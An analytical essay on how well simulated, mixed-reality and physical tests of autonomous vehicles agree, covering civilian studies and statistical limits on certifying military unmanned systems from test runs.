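*Can combined virtual-real testing speed up autonomous vehicle testing?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports trials at Chang'an University of automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when a collision is close. The team used a digital twin to combine virtual scenarios with a real car on a test track. They ran four scenarios from the 2024 edition of C-NCAP, China's safety rating for new cars, at 30, 40 and 50 km/h. They repeated each experiment 15 times with real-world testing and 15 times with the mixed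 method. That makes 180 runs for each method if every scenario ran at every speed.

The team compared the car's recorded motion using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other without either turning back. The average ratio of these distances between mixed and real tests was close to 1.0, which presumably means that a mixed run differed from a real run about as much as two real runs differed from each other. The time to collision at which the brakes came on did not differ significantly between mixed and real tests. Pure simulation differed significantly from the real tests, and its figures were 0.528 metres per second higher for speed and 1.150 metres per second squared higher for acceleration than the mixed method's. Mixed testing cut testing time by about 40 to 70 per cent.

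These are good results, but a significance test can miss a real difference when there are few runs, as with the ten missile shots. If the trigger time varies by about 0.1 seconds from run to run and the mixed method delays it by 0.05 seconds on average, a standard test with 15 runs of each kind would detect the delay only about one time in four. Yet at 50 km/h the car travels 0.7 metres during that delay. It would be more convincing to set the largest acceptable difference in advance, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

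Emergency braking is also a fairly easy case for mixed testing. A real car does the braking, which leaves little room for motion error, and the event lasts a few seconds. Sensing is harder to test. Weiguo notes in *An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform* that conventional tests of this type feed the car purely virtual sensor data, which leave out the effects of clutter, noise, temperature and weather. Engineers cannot model many of the physical factors involved. A car might therefore brake at the right moment for a virtual pedestrian but too late for a real one in drizzle.

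### VP-AutoTest's five stages

*VP-AutoTest*, a December 2025 study from a team mostly at Tongji University in Shanghai, covers more complicated traffic. The platform has 14 automated cars, a driverless target vehicle with a foam body for dangerous tests, and simulated traffic that reacts to the real cars. The team checked it against reality in five stages:

1. They ran each scenario for real, with the test car driving itself and people driving the others.
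2. They built the same scenario on the platform with a mixture of real and virtual vehicles.
3. They lined up the two recordings with dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes the time axis until the curves match as well as possible.
4. They condensed the recorded positions, speeds and accelerations with principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few combined ones.
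5. They scored the similarity of the results with five measures.

The table gives four of the scores. A perfect match scores 0 on the TIC and the root-mean-square error, and 1 on the other two measures.

| Scenario | Correlation | Root-mean-square error | TIC | Similarity of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 0.993 | 0.247 | 0.059 | 0.997 |
| Changing lanes | 0.985 | 0.393 | 0.092 | 0.982 |
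| Unprotected left turn | 0.989 | 0.378 | 0.075 | 0.999 |
| Roundabout | 0.985 | 0.431 | 0.101 | 0.991 |
| Junction without signals | 0.990 | 0.445 | 0.087 | 0.998 |

The team concludes that the differences are "within an acceptable range" and that the comparison validates the platform's credibility. But the team was evaluating its own platform and does not say how large a difference would be unacceptable. Under the digital-twin standard's minimum accuracy of 0.9, calculated as 1 minus the TIC, the roundabout result would have fallen short by 0.001. This comparison is rough because the team calculated the TIC after aligning and condensing the data.

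The mixed runs also oscillated more than the real ones. The Tongji team mainly blames delays in the system and the simplified models that move the background vehicles. The scores are poorly suited to detecting either delays or extra oscillation. Time warping can remove much of the effect of a delay, so a car that brakes half a second late may look almost perfect after alignment. The frequency measure, a cosine similarity, depends mostly on the strongest frequencies. If a real car's motion has a power of 100 in slow movements and 1 in fast oscillations, and the mixed run has 100 and 5, the score is still 0.999 even though the oscillations are five times as powerful.

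Small differences in motion can have large effects when vehicles react to one another. In another of the platform's trials, three real and three virtual cars crossed a junction using a cooperative method that had worked well in simulation. One car slowed more gently than it had in simulation, which caused another to make an emergency stop in the middle of the junction. All six got through safely. A measure of average similarity could easily miss an event like this, so testers should also compare the stops, near misses and collisions in each run.

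### One small car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did compare outcomes. Working in Munich, independently of the Chinese platforms, they tested a small model car in four ways:

- In pure simulation, the car and everything it sensed were virtual.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moved around a real room but received simulated sensor data.
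- In mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and software added virtual objects to the data.
- In real-world testing, the car, the track and the obstacles were all real.

The team tried two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, trained on about 180,000 samples from a real track. The other used a depth sensor to find obstacles and a separate program to plan a path round them. Both completed an easy course in all four kinds of test. The harder courses gave these numbers of failed runs, where a failure was a collision or leaving the lane:

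| System and course | Reality | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

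In pure simulation, the camera network failed on a course it could drive in reality and passed in a room where it actually failed every time. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row. For the depth-sensor system, the collisions also happened in the same place as in reality, though the car left the lane at slightly different points. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing produced two failures, but one was a collision with a different obstacle, so even these did not really match the real failures.

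The results suggest that realistic sensing mattered more than realistic motion. In pure simulation, the car turned left too tightly, and its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real 1.79 metres. Using the real car removed that error, but the camera network still failed all five runs, and its path was slightly further from the real one than before (3.55 metres instead of 3.25). The failures disappeared only when the network received real camera images with virtual obstacles added, which reduced the gap between the paths to 0.30 metres. On a measure of image similarity where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated views of obstacles scored 0.21 and the mixed ones 0.93.

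In a further experiment, the team bypassed the sensor in the depth-sensor system and gave the planning program the obstacles' true positions. The system then completed all eight runs in reality and all eight in simulation. Its real-world failures had come from poor obstacle detection, and they did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

With only eight runs, four failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. The team used two indoor tracks and a simulator whose images were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the sensing error. The car also moved at less than a metre a second in the speed-control tests, so its tyres probably never came close to losing grip. Motion errors could matter much more for a heavy vehicle on mud.

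### A full-size car at the limit of its grip

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) covers the J-turn, in which tyres do reach their limits. The car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. The paper compares simulated J-turns with those of a full-size Mini Cooper. The two matched in change of heading, sideways slip and speed-adjusted rate of rotation, but not in measures of force or in how far the car rolled to one side.

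Testers therefore have to judge agreement separately for each quantity. They could use this simulation to predict whether a vehicle ends up facing the right way, but not whether a taller vehicle would tip over.

The same study also shows that a high success rate may not hold outside the training conditions. The controller had succeeded in 90.11 per cent of runs on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. In 1,152 simulated trials with different weather, starting conditions and settings, it met the team's criteria for a successful turn only 16.9 per cent of the time. Part of the fall came from deliberate changes to the controller's own settings, so the road alone does not explain it. Still, comparing simulation with reality only on dry asphalt would not have revealed the fall.

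### False confidence and false alarms

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead testers, false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulator misses a failure that happens in reality, as with the camera network in the unfamiliar room, so a dangerous vehicle may enter service. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not happen in reality, as with the same network on the bend, and it wastes engineers' time.

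*VP-AutoTest*'s method for checking whether a safety driver needed to take over could give misleading results. After a takeover, the platform copies the situation into a simulation and lets the driving software continue. In one left turn, the safety driver slowed down for an oncoming car. In the simulation, the software went first and the oncoming car slowed to let it through, which the team took as evidence that the takeover was inappropriate. But the real oncoming driver, travelling at 19 km/h, might not have given way as the simulated one did.

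Overall agreement between simulated and real tests can be high even when the simulator misses important failures. Suppose testers simulate 1,000 scenarios and then repeat them all in real tests. The vehicle fails 100 scenarios in simulation, and 60 of these also fail in reality. It passes the other 900 in simulation, but 9 of these fail in reality. The two methods agree on 951 scenarios, or 95 per cent, but the simulation missed 9 of the 69 real failures, or 13 per cent.

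In practice, testers cannot repeat every simulated test on real equipment, and they have good reason to repeat the simulated failures first. This would reveal the 40 false alarms but none of the 9 missed failures, which are all among the simulated passes. Repeating 50 randomly chosen passes would give about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one missed failure.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has adopted random checks of this kind. Under its draft protocol (Euro NCAP, 2024), manufacturers predict their cars' results by simulation. Euro NCAP then selects scenarios at random, tests them physically and compares the results with the simulated data. If they do not match well enough, the manufacturer may have to simulate again. The full version, *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), set January 2026 as the implementation date. As Lambertenghi,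 Weissl and colleagues note, the protocol allows idealised sensing in some procedures, so a good result does not show that a car's sensors are reliable.

### What 235 studies measured

The same 2026 work also surveys wider research on the sim-to-real gap. The team searched 4,195 publications and found 235 original studies that measured the gap in tests of driving systems or tried to reduce it. About 76 per cent tried to reduce it, and 94 per cent reported some way of measuring or checking their results. But the checks were usually narrow. The team sorted the main measures into four families (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes), and only 61 studies, about a quarter, used more than one family. Nine used three or more, and three used all four.

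Success on one measure may have no effect on the next. Better-looking simulated images might leave the car's driving unchanged, while a small timing error could turn a pass into a collision if the car was already braking at the last moment. To find out which errors matter, researchers have to trace them from the sensor to the car's behaviour and then to the test result. Using several families does not guarantee this, and the mapping could not establish how many studies did it. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues recommend that researchers run matched simulated and physical tests and publish the full table of passes and failures. Outsiders would have trouble checking most of the existing work, since 80 per cent of the studies reported no public code, data or other material.

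### Whether continual correction closes the gap

Supporters of parallel intelligence can argue that the simulation does not have to be accurate at the start, because parallel execution keeps correcting it. *Decision technologies of simulation to reality for autonomous driving* (2024), a Chinese survey, says that parallel intelligence "markedly reduces" the difference between simulated and real driving, but its abstract gives no figures for the difference before and after.

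Using real trials to correct a simulator fixes only the errors those trials expose, though a correction can carry over to similar conditions. If engineers correct a simulated tyre's grip using tests at 10 metres a second, the simulation should also improve at 12, because much the same physics applies. But suppose a simulator overestimates how far away a vehicle can detect a person, by 20 per cent in clear air and by 60 per cent in smoke. Three rounds of real trials in clear air might reduce the clear-air error to 10, 5 and then 2 per cent. The smoke error would probably stay near 60 per cent, even as the simulator's published score improved with each round.

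The Munich model car provides some evidence of this. Its digital twin's turning radius was off by 0.16 metres on right turns and 0.81 metres on left turns. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that engineers had calibrated the twin on right turns and that the real car steered differently to the left. If so, the calibration did not carry over even to the same manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

Real trials also tend to leave out the conditions where a simulation most needs correcting. Because a failed J-turn is dangerous, Chandra Shekar and colleagues used simulation to choose safe conditions for the real car. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the real trials better at finding conditions that the simulation wrongly classed as safe than those it wrongly classed as dangerous. A parallel-testing loop that selects hard cases would do better, provided that the simulation correctly identifies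 them. Nothing in the simulation would have marked the unfamiliar room in Munich as hard, because the simulated car passed there every time.

Comparisons between simulated and real tests also go out of date when engineers retrain the driving software, and an update to the simulator may make it more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others. After each round of corrections, engineers should measure the remaining error in each condition with real trials that were not used for the corrections. They should report no figure for smoke until they have run real trials in smoke.

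Correcting a simulator's results sometimes takes less work than correcting the simulator. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a method that estimates the simulator's average error from scenes tested both in simulation and in reality, then uses that estimate to correct the results from a larger set of simulated scenes. In a simple version, suppose simulated cars come within 5.0 metres of another vehicle on average, while real cars in the same scenes come within 4.6. The simulated distance is 0.4 metres too high, so an average of 5.3 metres in the larger set would be corrected to 4.9. In the study's test on real driving at junctions, 138 real scenes combined with simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real scenes alone.

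That is close to a sixfold saving, and the simulator's results need only rise and fall with the real ones, not match them. The correlation here was 0.995, which is not surprising because the simulator had rebuilt its scenes from recordings of the real drives and the same driving software controlled both versions. The method would save much less for an unrecorded battle. It would also give the wrong answer if the average error in the new scenes differed from that in the matched ones.

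### Jamming, smoke, damage and deception

The mapping study covers English-language, peer-reviewed research on civilian driving, so it cannot show what the PLA has measured in private. It does indicate how little open evidence exists for some of the conditions that matter most in combat.

The civilian research most relevant to jamming concerns communications and localisation (a vehicle's estimate of its own position). Three of the 235 studies covered communications. Seven covered localisation, but none treated it as the main part of the gap. Ordinary radio interference is also a poor guide to a jammer whose operator changes frequency when the vehicle does.

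The closest evidence on smoke comes from three studies that produced artificial rain, fog or spray in chambers, which can show how water droplets affect a camera or lidar. Military smoke has different particles, may also block infrared light, and drifts in uneven patches, so a sensor model that works in fog could still be badly wrong in smoke.

None of the mapping's categories covers battle damage or deliberate deception. Testers could compare real and simulated behaviour after simple damage, such as a disconnected sensor, but a blast that bends the suspension and shifts several sensors at once would be much harder to reproduce.

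Deception is the hardest of the four because the simulation has to predict what people will do as well as how the vehicle will respond. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) finds that simulations only partly reflect how road users interact, and that local driving habits can make a large difference. Researchers can at least film those road users, whereas a matched test with a dummy could measure whether the vehicle mistakes it for a person, but not how often an enemy would use one or what the enemy would try next.

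Chinese laboratories may already have some of the missing comparisons, since T/CICC 02008 covers jamming and requires testers to compare scores across its three stages. Even a few published reports giving the numbers of false alarms and missed failures would be more direct evidence about military equipment than the civilian driving studies.

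## Whether combined testing can certify behaviour nobody specified

Matched trials show how well a simulation agrees with reality in situations that testers have tried both in simulation and physically. The most ambitious claim for combined testing is that a programme of simulated, mixed and physical trials, which keeps producing new scenarios and correcting its own models, can certify a learning system even in situations that nobody described in advance.

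Published work comes close to claiming that combined testing can certify behaviour nobody specified, but does not quite do so. The boldest wording is in T/CICC 02008, the voluntary standard for groups of unmanned vehicles. Its drafters write that closed-loop verification through three stages of testing can "ensure" (确保) an unmanned system's reliability from theoretical design to practical use. They make no exception for unplanned situations, although they also call for tests under "preset" environmental conditions. Liu and colleagues write that their parallel-battlefield architecture "effectively met" the need to evaluate and upgrade intelligent unmanned systems, but their evidence is a feasibility analysis. Fei-Yue Wang's 2021 argument that artificial worlds can largely eliminate black swans is perhaps closest in spirit, since a black swan is something nobody expected.

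Other supporters promise less. Li and colleagues promised harder tests and faster evaluation in 2019, and Zhong and colleagues list shorter trials, lower costs, compatibility and ease of use as benefits.

These statements mix three different claims:

- Discovery: combined testing finds failures that nobody foresaw.
- Frequency: it puts an upper limit on how often the system will fail.
- Certification: it shows that the system is fit for use in situations that nobody described.

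One failed run, confirmed on a test range, is enough to show that a failure can occur. Estimating how often it occurs requires counting failures across runs that represent real use. Certification requires evidence about situations that none of the runs included.

### Finding failures that nobody foresaw

There is good evidence for the discovery claim, at least in simulation. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adapts to the system under test as results come in. Testers first run a surrogate, a stand-in such as an earlier version of the system, many times. They use the results to train a neural network to predict, from the opening moments of a situation, whether the surrogate will fail. They then test the actual system mostly in situations where the network predicts failure,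 and retrain the network after every 5,000 tests. For a small share of the tests, they instead draw situations at random from ordinary use.

The Tsinghua team tried this on three simulated tasks, with 150,000 tests of each. In one, three predators chased prey. In another, three agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. In the third, a two-legged walker crossed pits and stumps. With 5 per cent of tests drawn at random, the network changed as follows:

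| Task | Flagged situations that really caused failure | Failing situations that the network flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing prey | 5.8% → 31.5% | 55.5% → 14.4% |
| Reaching landmarks | 13.7% → 71.5% | 36.8% → 43.5% |
| Walking | 17.2% → 45.1% | 41.1% → 15.8% |

Testers found many more failures for the same effort. But in two of the three tasks, the network came to miss most failing situations, because it had learned to recognise some failures at the expense of others. When the team removed the random tests, the share of failing situations that the network flagged in the walking task fell to 4.5 per cent.

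Yang and colleagues write that random sampling "can guarantee 100% coverage of the failure states with probability one". This is true only if the number of tests is unlimited. Suppose one kind of failure occurs in one in a million ordinary situations, and the network never flags it. If 5 per cent of tests are drawn at random, each test has a 1 in 20 million chance of finding the failure, and 150,000 tests together have less than a 1 per cent chance. If the situation that causes the failure never occurs in the ordinary use that testers sample from, random sampling will never find it.

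When tests are scarce, the team uses three networks trained on different surrogates and adjusts only the weight given to each. In all three tasks, the method gave at least 92 per cent of the weight to the best-matched network. However, the team had trained that network on the system under test, so the candidates already included the right one. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) acknowledges that its results may likewise suffer if the real vehicle is not among the models that testers assumed. This is a real risk for equipment with a new design.

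### What 3,000 clean runs show

The frequency claim has a firm mathematical basis. *A Theoretical Foundation of Intelligence Testing and Its Application for Intelligent Vehicles*, published in 2021 by Li Li, Zheng Nanning and Fei-Yue Wang, borrows from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of how many examples a program needs to learn a rule. "Approximately" allows for a small error rate, *ε*, and "probably" for a small chance, *δ*, that the conclusion is wrong. Testers face a similar problem, since they see only a sample of scenarios and must draw a conclusion about the rest. Li, Zheng and Wang conclude that intelligent vehicles are testable if the scenarios are "well defined and appropriately sampled".

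The simplest case is one in which no run fails. Suppose a vehicle's true failure rate is at least *ε*, and testers draw their runs independently from the situations they care about. Each run succeeds with a probability of at most 1 − *ε*, so the probability that all *n* runs succeed is at most

*(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)*

Testers want this probability to be no greater than *δ*, which requires

*n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε*

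For a failure rate of 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, *ε* is 0.001 and *δ* is 0.05. Since ln 20 is about 3, the formula gives about 3,000 runs. By the same formula, 300 runs without a collision support a collision rate below 1 per cent.

The formula does not include the number of possible scenarios, so testing 3,000 chosen at random is enough to put an upper limit on the average failure rate, even across 10 million. This is the best answer to the Chinese experts who argue that nobody can evaluate an autonomous weapon because nobody can test it in every scenario.

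An average can hide a serious weakness, though. Suppose a vehicle fails whenever it meets a dummy and otherwise never fails, and one run in 2,000 includes a dummy. It has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The conclusion that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs would be correct, since its true rate is one in 2,000, but the vehicle would still be useless against an enemy with dummies.

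### Covering the space instead of averaging over it

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, object to averages because a car can pass as "intelligent enough" while failing in a rare kind of situation. The team, which includes Li Li, tries to cover the whole scenario space instead.

Each scenario is a point in the space, and its coordinates are settings such as another driver's preferred speed and willingness to give way. The team assumes that the car's result at one point, pass or fail, would be the same throughout a small sphere around that point. Each round adds 200 points, and the program moves them apart as if they repelled one another, so that they fill the gaps. Failures get smaller spheres and repel new points less strongly, so later rounds search more closely around them. Testing stops when the spheres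 fill enough of the space.

In simulation, the method found more failures than two standard sampling methods with the same number of runs, although one of the two covered the space better. The task was to follow a car while another cut in. The vehicle under test followed a simple rule, speeding up when the gap ahead was large enough and braking otherwise, so the study is better evidence about the search method than about learned driving.

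The assumption about spheres suits a simple rule but is much less safe for a neural network, which may respond correctly at one point and wrongly at another very close to it. Smaller spheres would reduce this risk, but the number of scenarios needed grows very quickly as the spheres shrink. In three dimensions, if the space is a cube with sides of 1, a sphere of radius 0.06, one of the sizes the team used, fills about 0.09 per cent of it, so full coverage needs at least 1,105 scenarios. The team lists seven settings for a single driver, and in seven dimensions the minimum is about 76 million.

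Ge and colleagues intend the method to continue throughout a vehicle's life, including when the vehicle learns or receives upgrades. Full coverage of the test space would be stronger evidence than a low average, because it would leave no large region of failure there. But the space in their study contains only settings for other drivers, so a program could cover all of it without producing a camouflage net.

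### Situations missing from the plan

Clean runs in a simulator support a claim about how a system will behave in the field only if four conditions hold. The scenario space must contain the situations that matter. The sample must reflect how often those situations occur, or testers must be able to correct for the difference. Simulated outcomes must match real ones. The system in the field must be the one that testers tested.

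The best defence of the premise about the scenario space is that most new situations consist of familiar parts. A vehicle that stops for anything solid does not need a separate test for every solid object. Engineers can also add situations from accident reports and generative models. A swarm is a harder case because familiar drones in a familiar place can produce new behaviour.

The objection is that a learned system may not divide the world into the same categories as its engineers. The engineers might regard a net as an obstacle, while the vehicle treats it as a bush and drives through. Li, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Artificial intelligence test* that describing the tasks for a test and checking all the tasks that may arise are both necessary and difficult.

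Coverage figures can give a false impression of completeness. CICC's testability standard, *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), defines the coverage of critical scenarios as

*critical scenarios covered / critical scenarios planned*

A team that plans 200 scenarios and runs 190 of them scores 95 per cent. If it deletes the ten unrun scenarios from the plan, it scores 100 per cent without further testing. The standard measures coverage of attack strategies the same way, so an attack that nobody thought of has no effect on the score. These ratios are useful for checking whether a team carried out its plan, but they provide no evidence that the plan was complete.

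A demanding test plan can also omit what matters most. Cui Ruijing, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法*, find that badly chosen indicators have made some Chinese operational tests little more than performance tests in extreme environments. For example, an unmanned vehicle might spend weeks in severe cold without anyone finding out whether it can complete a reconnaissance mission. The team proposes deriving the indicators from the mission by breaking it into smaller tasks, and illustrates the method with a drone. This should bring more relevant situations into the plan, but people still have to think of the tasks.

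### An enemy who changes the odds

The weighting in dense reinforcement learning works only if testers know how often each danger occurs in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot observe these frequencies directly, so they estimate them from data on surrogates.

When the frequencies are uncertain, testers can still put an upper limit on the field failure rate. If no situation is more than *K* times as common in the field as in the tests, the field failure rate is at most *K* times the test failure rate. Suppose dummies appear in 1 per cent of test encounters, but the enemy uses them in 80 per cent of real ones. *K* is then 80, and the 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit of only 8 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

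Testing each tactic separately is much better. If a vehicle fails less than once in 1,000 encounters with each of 20 tactics, it also fails less than once in 1,000 encounters overall, however the enemy mixes them. To be 95 per cent confident about all 20, testers can allow a 0.25 per cent chance of error for each tactic. This takes about 6,000 runs without a failure per tactic, or 120,000 in all, which a fast simulation could complete. The frequency claim therefore still holds against an enemy who only switches between known tactics.

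If an enemy invents a twenty-first tactic, the limit no longer holds, because that tactic occurs in the field but never in the tests. Civilian methods give little help with this problem. Ge and colleagues, for instance, deliberately restrict their tests to drivers who behave reasonably and do not try to cause accidents. The red-blue contests that Liu and colleagues propose would find some new tactics early, but only those the simulator allows.

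### How many live trials the simulation needs

If the real failure rate inside the scenario space exceeds the simulated rate by at most *d*, then 3,000 simulated runs without a failure imply that the real rate there is below 0.001 + *d*.

To estimate *d*, testers can repeat randomly chosen simulated scenarios with real equipment. If they repeat 30 and the real vehicle never fails where the simulated one passed, the same formula gives an upper limit on *d* of about 10 per cent. To bring that limit below 0.001, they would need about 3,000 clean live trials, which would support the low failure rate without any simulation.

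Supporters can reasonably reply that well-tested physics and cheaper trials of separate parts are also evidence that *d* is small. This argument is weakest for learned perception, as the model car in Munich showed.

Large groups of machines make the shortage of live trials worse. In *基于任务可靠性的无人集群作战试验方案设计*, Wang Jingyu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), mostly from the National University of Defense Technology, note that operational tests of drone swarms are expensive and slow. They model how reliably a swarm can complete reconnaissance, strike and combined missions in a test, then use a program to search for test plans that best balance reliability and cost. This could help testers avoid wasting live flights, but it does not give them thousands of flights to measure *d*.

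### Software that changes after the test

Testers can try an exact copy of the software that troops will use. If engineers then freeze that version, it is fairly safe to assume that troops are using the software that was tested, though the hardware still changes as cameras get dirty and tyres wear.

In practice, the armed forces may not want to freeze the system. In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, engineers at the British defence company QinetiQ, warn that a new version may go through acceptance testing while ideas about how to use the system are still developing, so there may be "no stable baseline" to accept. Chen Yiling, Chen Qin and colleagues (2025), in *智能化武器系统中软件保障发展趋势探究*, argue that software support, once secondary, is now central to the effectiveness of intelligent weapons. If they are right, a military that stopped updating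 its weapons to preserve their test results would lose much of that effectiveness.

Less obviously, repeated testing during development can lead engineers to overstate their confidence in a system. Suppose they produce 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 0.001, and give each version 3,000 fresh runs. Any one version has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, but there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will have one. If the engineers report only that version, they will greatly overstate their confidence in it. They can allow for the 20 attempts by deciding in advance to require about 6,000 clean runs of each version. Reusing the same 3,000 scenarios after every repair is worse still, because the engineers may have fixed only the failures that those scenarios revealed.

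Learning after the test weakens the evidence further. A vehicle that adjusts its own model weights in the field becomes a new version that nobody decided to release. It might perform better, but nobody can establish this from the earlier version's failure-free test runs.

### The limit set by uncovered situations

The effect of missing situations can be calculated. Let *u* be the share of field situations that lie outside the scenario space. The vehicle's failure rate in the field is

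*(1 − u) × (failure rate inside the space) + u × (failure rate outside it)*

The failure rate inside the space is at most 0.001 + *d*. Without any evidence from outside the space, testers have to allow for the possibility that the vehicle always fails there, so the limit on the field failure rate becomes

*(1 − u)(0.001 + d) + u*

If 1 per cent of field situations lie outside the space and the simulation is perfect, *u* is 0.01, *d* is 0 and the limit is about 0.011. That is 11 times the rate that the clean runs seemed to support. More simulated runs hardly help:

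| Clean simulated runs | Limit if *u* = 0 | Limit if *u* = 0.001 | Limit if *u* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0110 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0101 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

With *u* at 0.01, a thousand times as many runs lower the limit by less than a tenth. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about situations outside the space, and the extra runs add evidence only about those inside it. The certification claim therefore fails in its general form, because no number of simulated runs can show that a system is safe in situations the simulator cannot represent.

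The limit is pessimistic, because a well-designed vehicle will probably handle many unfamiliar situations correctly. To look for evidence of this, testers can ask an independent team to present the vehicle with objects and tactics on a range that are missing from the scenario space. Suppose the vehicle fails in 2 of 20 such trials. If those trials fairly represent situations outside the space, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate there is below about 28 per cent. With *u* at 0.01 and *d* at 0, the overall limit then falls from 0.011 to about 0.004.

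That is a large improvement for 20 trials, and it comes from physical testing that nobody planned in detail. But it relies on the assumption that the team's surprises resemble those that will occur in the field. Engineers may think of nets and dummies but miss something obvious to an enemy soldier. The team also cannot reuse a surprise once the developers know about it.

### Field data and limits on use

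Supporters can reply that *u* need not stay the same. Each time a vehicle meets something new in the field, engineers can add it to the scenario space, as parallel testing is designed to do. Testers can also estimate *u* from field records. If they check 300 randomly chosen field encounters and find that the scenario space could describe all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that *u* is below 0.01. To be equally confident that it is below 0.001, they need about 3,000 such encounters.

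If some encounters are new, testers can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet recorded as

*kinds recorded exactly once / total encounters*

For example, if 14 kinds of situation each appear only once among 2,000 encounters, the estimate is 0.007, even after engineers have added all 14 to the scenario space. This is a sensible warning that more surprises remain, but the method works only if future encounters resemble past ones and the records distinguish a net from a bush. Records from peacetime exercises would give a very poor estimate of *u* for the first week of a war.

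Commanders can also reduce *u* by restricting where and when they use the vehicle. If testers have covered dry roads by day, an order not to use it at night or in snow keeps it out of many situations they haven't covered. This works well for a supply lorry on a military base, but is less reliable near an enemy, who can lay smoke around a vehicle approved only for clear air.

The vehicle could instead monitor its surroundings and call an operator when it does not recognise them. Suppose *u* is 0.01, the monitor notices 80 per cent of the situations outside the space, and the operator always handles them safely. With *d* at 0, the limit falls to about 0.003. But testers have to find out whether the monitor does notice 80 per cent. T/CICC 02008 bases its score for detecting abnormal events on events that testers have preset, such as a disconnected sensor, so a high score is only weak evidence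 that the monitor would notice an event nobody had imagined. The vehicle may also be unable to reach the operator, since an enemy can jam the radio.

### Monitoring in service and retesting

Monitoring equipment in service provides evidence that no earlier test could. CICC's testability standard measures how many of a system's key inputs are monitored for drift, a gradual change in the data it receives. It also measures the time between a fault and a useful alarm. If a vehicle's camera images steadily darkened over a winter, a drift monitor could warn engineers before the vehicle began to miss obstacles. But a single net on a track would probably not change the averages enough to cause an alarm.

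Some faults will be discovered only when they cause a failure. If a fault affects one mission in 1,000 and a fleet completes 50 missions a day, the first failure will occur after about 20 days on average. Engineers could then withdraw the fleet and repair the fault, which works well when failures are independent accidents. But an enemy might discover the same fault in one captured vehicle and wait to use it against the whole fleet on a single day. Every vehicle with the same software could then fail before anyone had time to respond.

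Testers need new evidence after a repair or any other update. *Reflections on the Test Evaluation of Military Intelligent Equipment* (2024) proposes dividing the work into specification tests, capability assessment and evaluation of the system's state, and checking added intelligence in small closed loops. The paper presents a technical framework rather than trial results, but short cycles suit equipment whose software changes often.

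Weekly updates would cause little difficulty for the simulated part of each cycle, because 100 simulators working in real time could complete 3,000 ten-minute runs in five hours. The results of the live trials that measure *d*, and of the surprise trials outside the scenario space, also apply to the old version. If testers can carry out only 30 live trials a month, they can either release updates less often or accept much weaker evidence for each one. A reasonable compromise would be to let engineers correct a map or a display every week, but hold back changes to perception and decision-making until there are enough live trials to test them.
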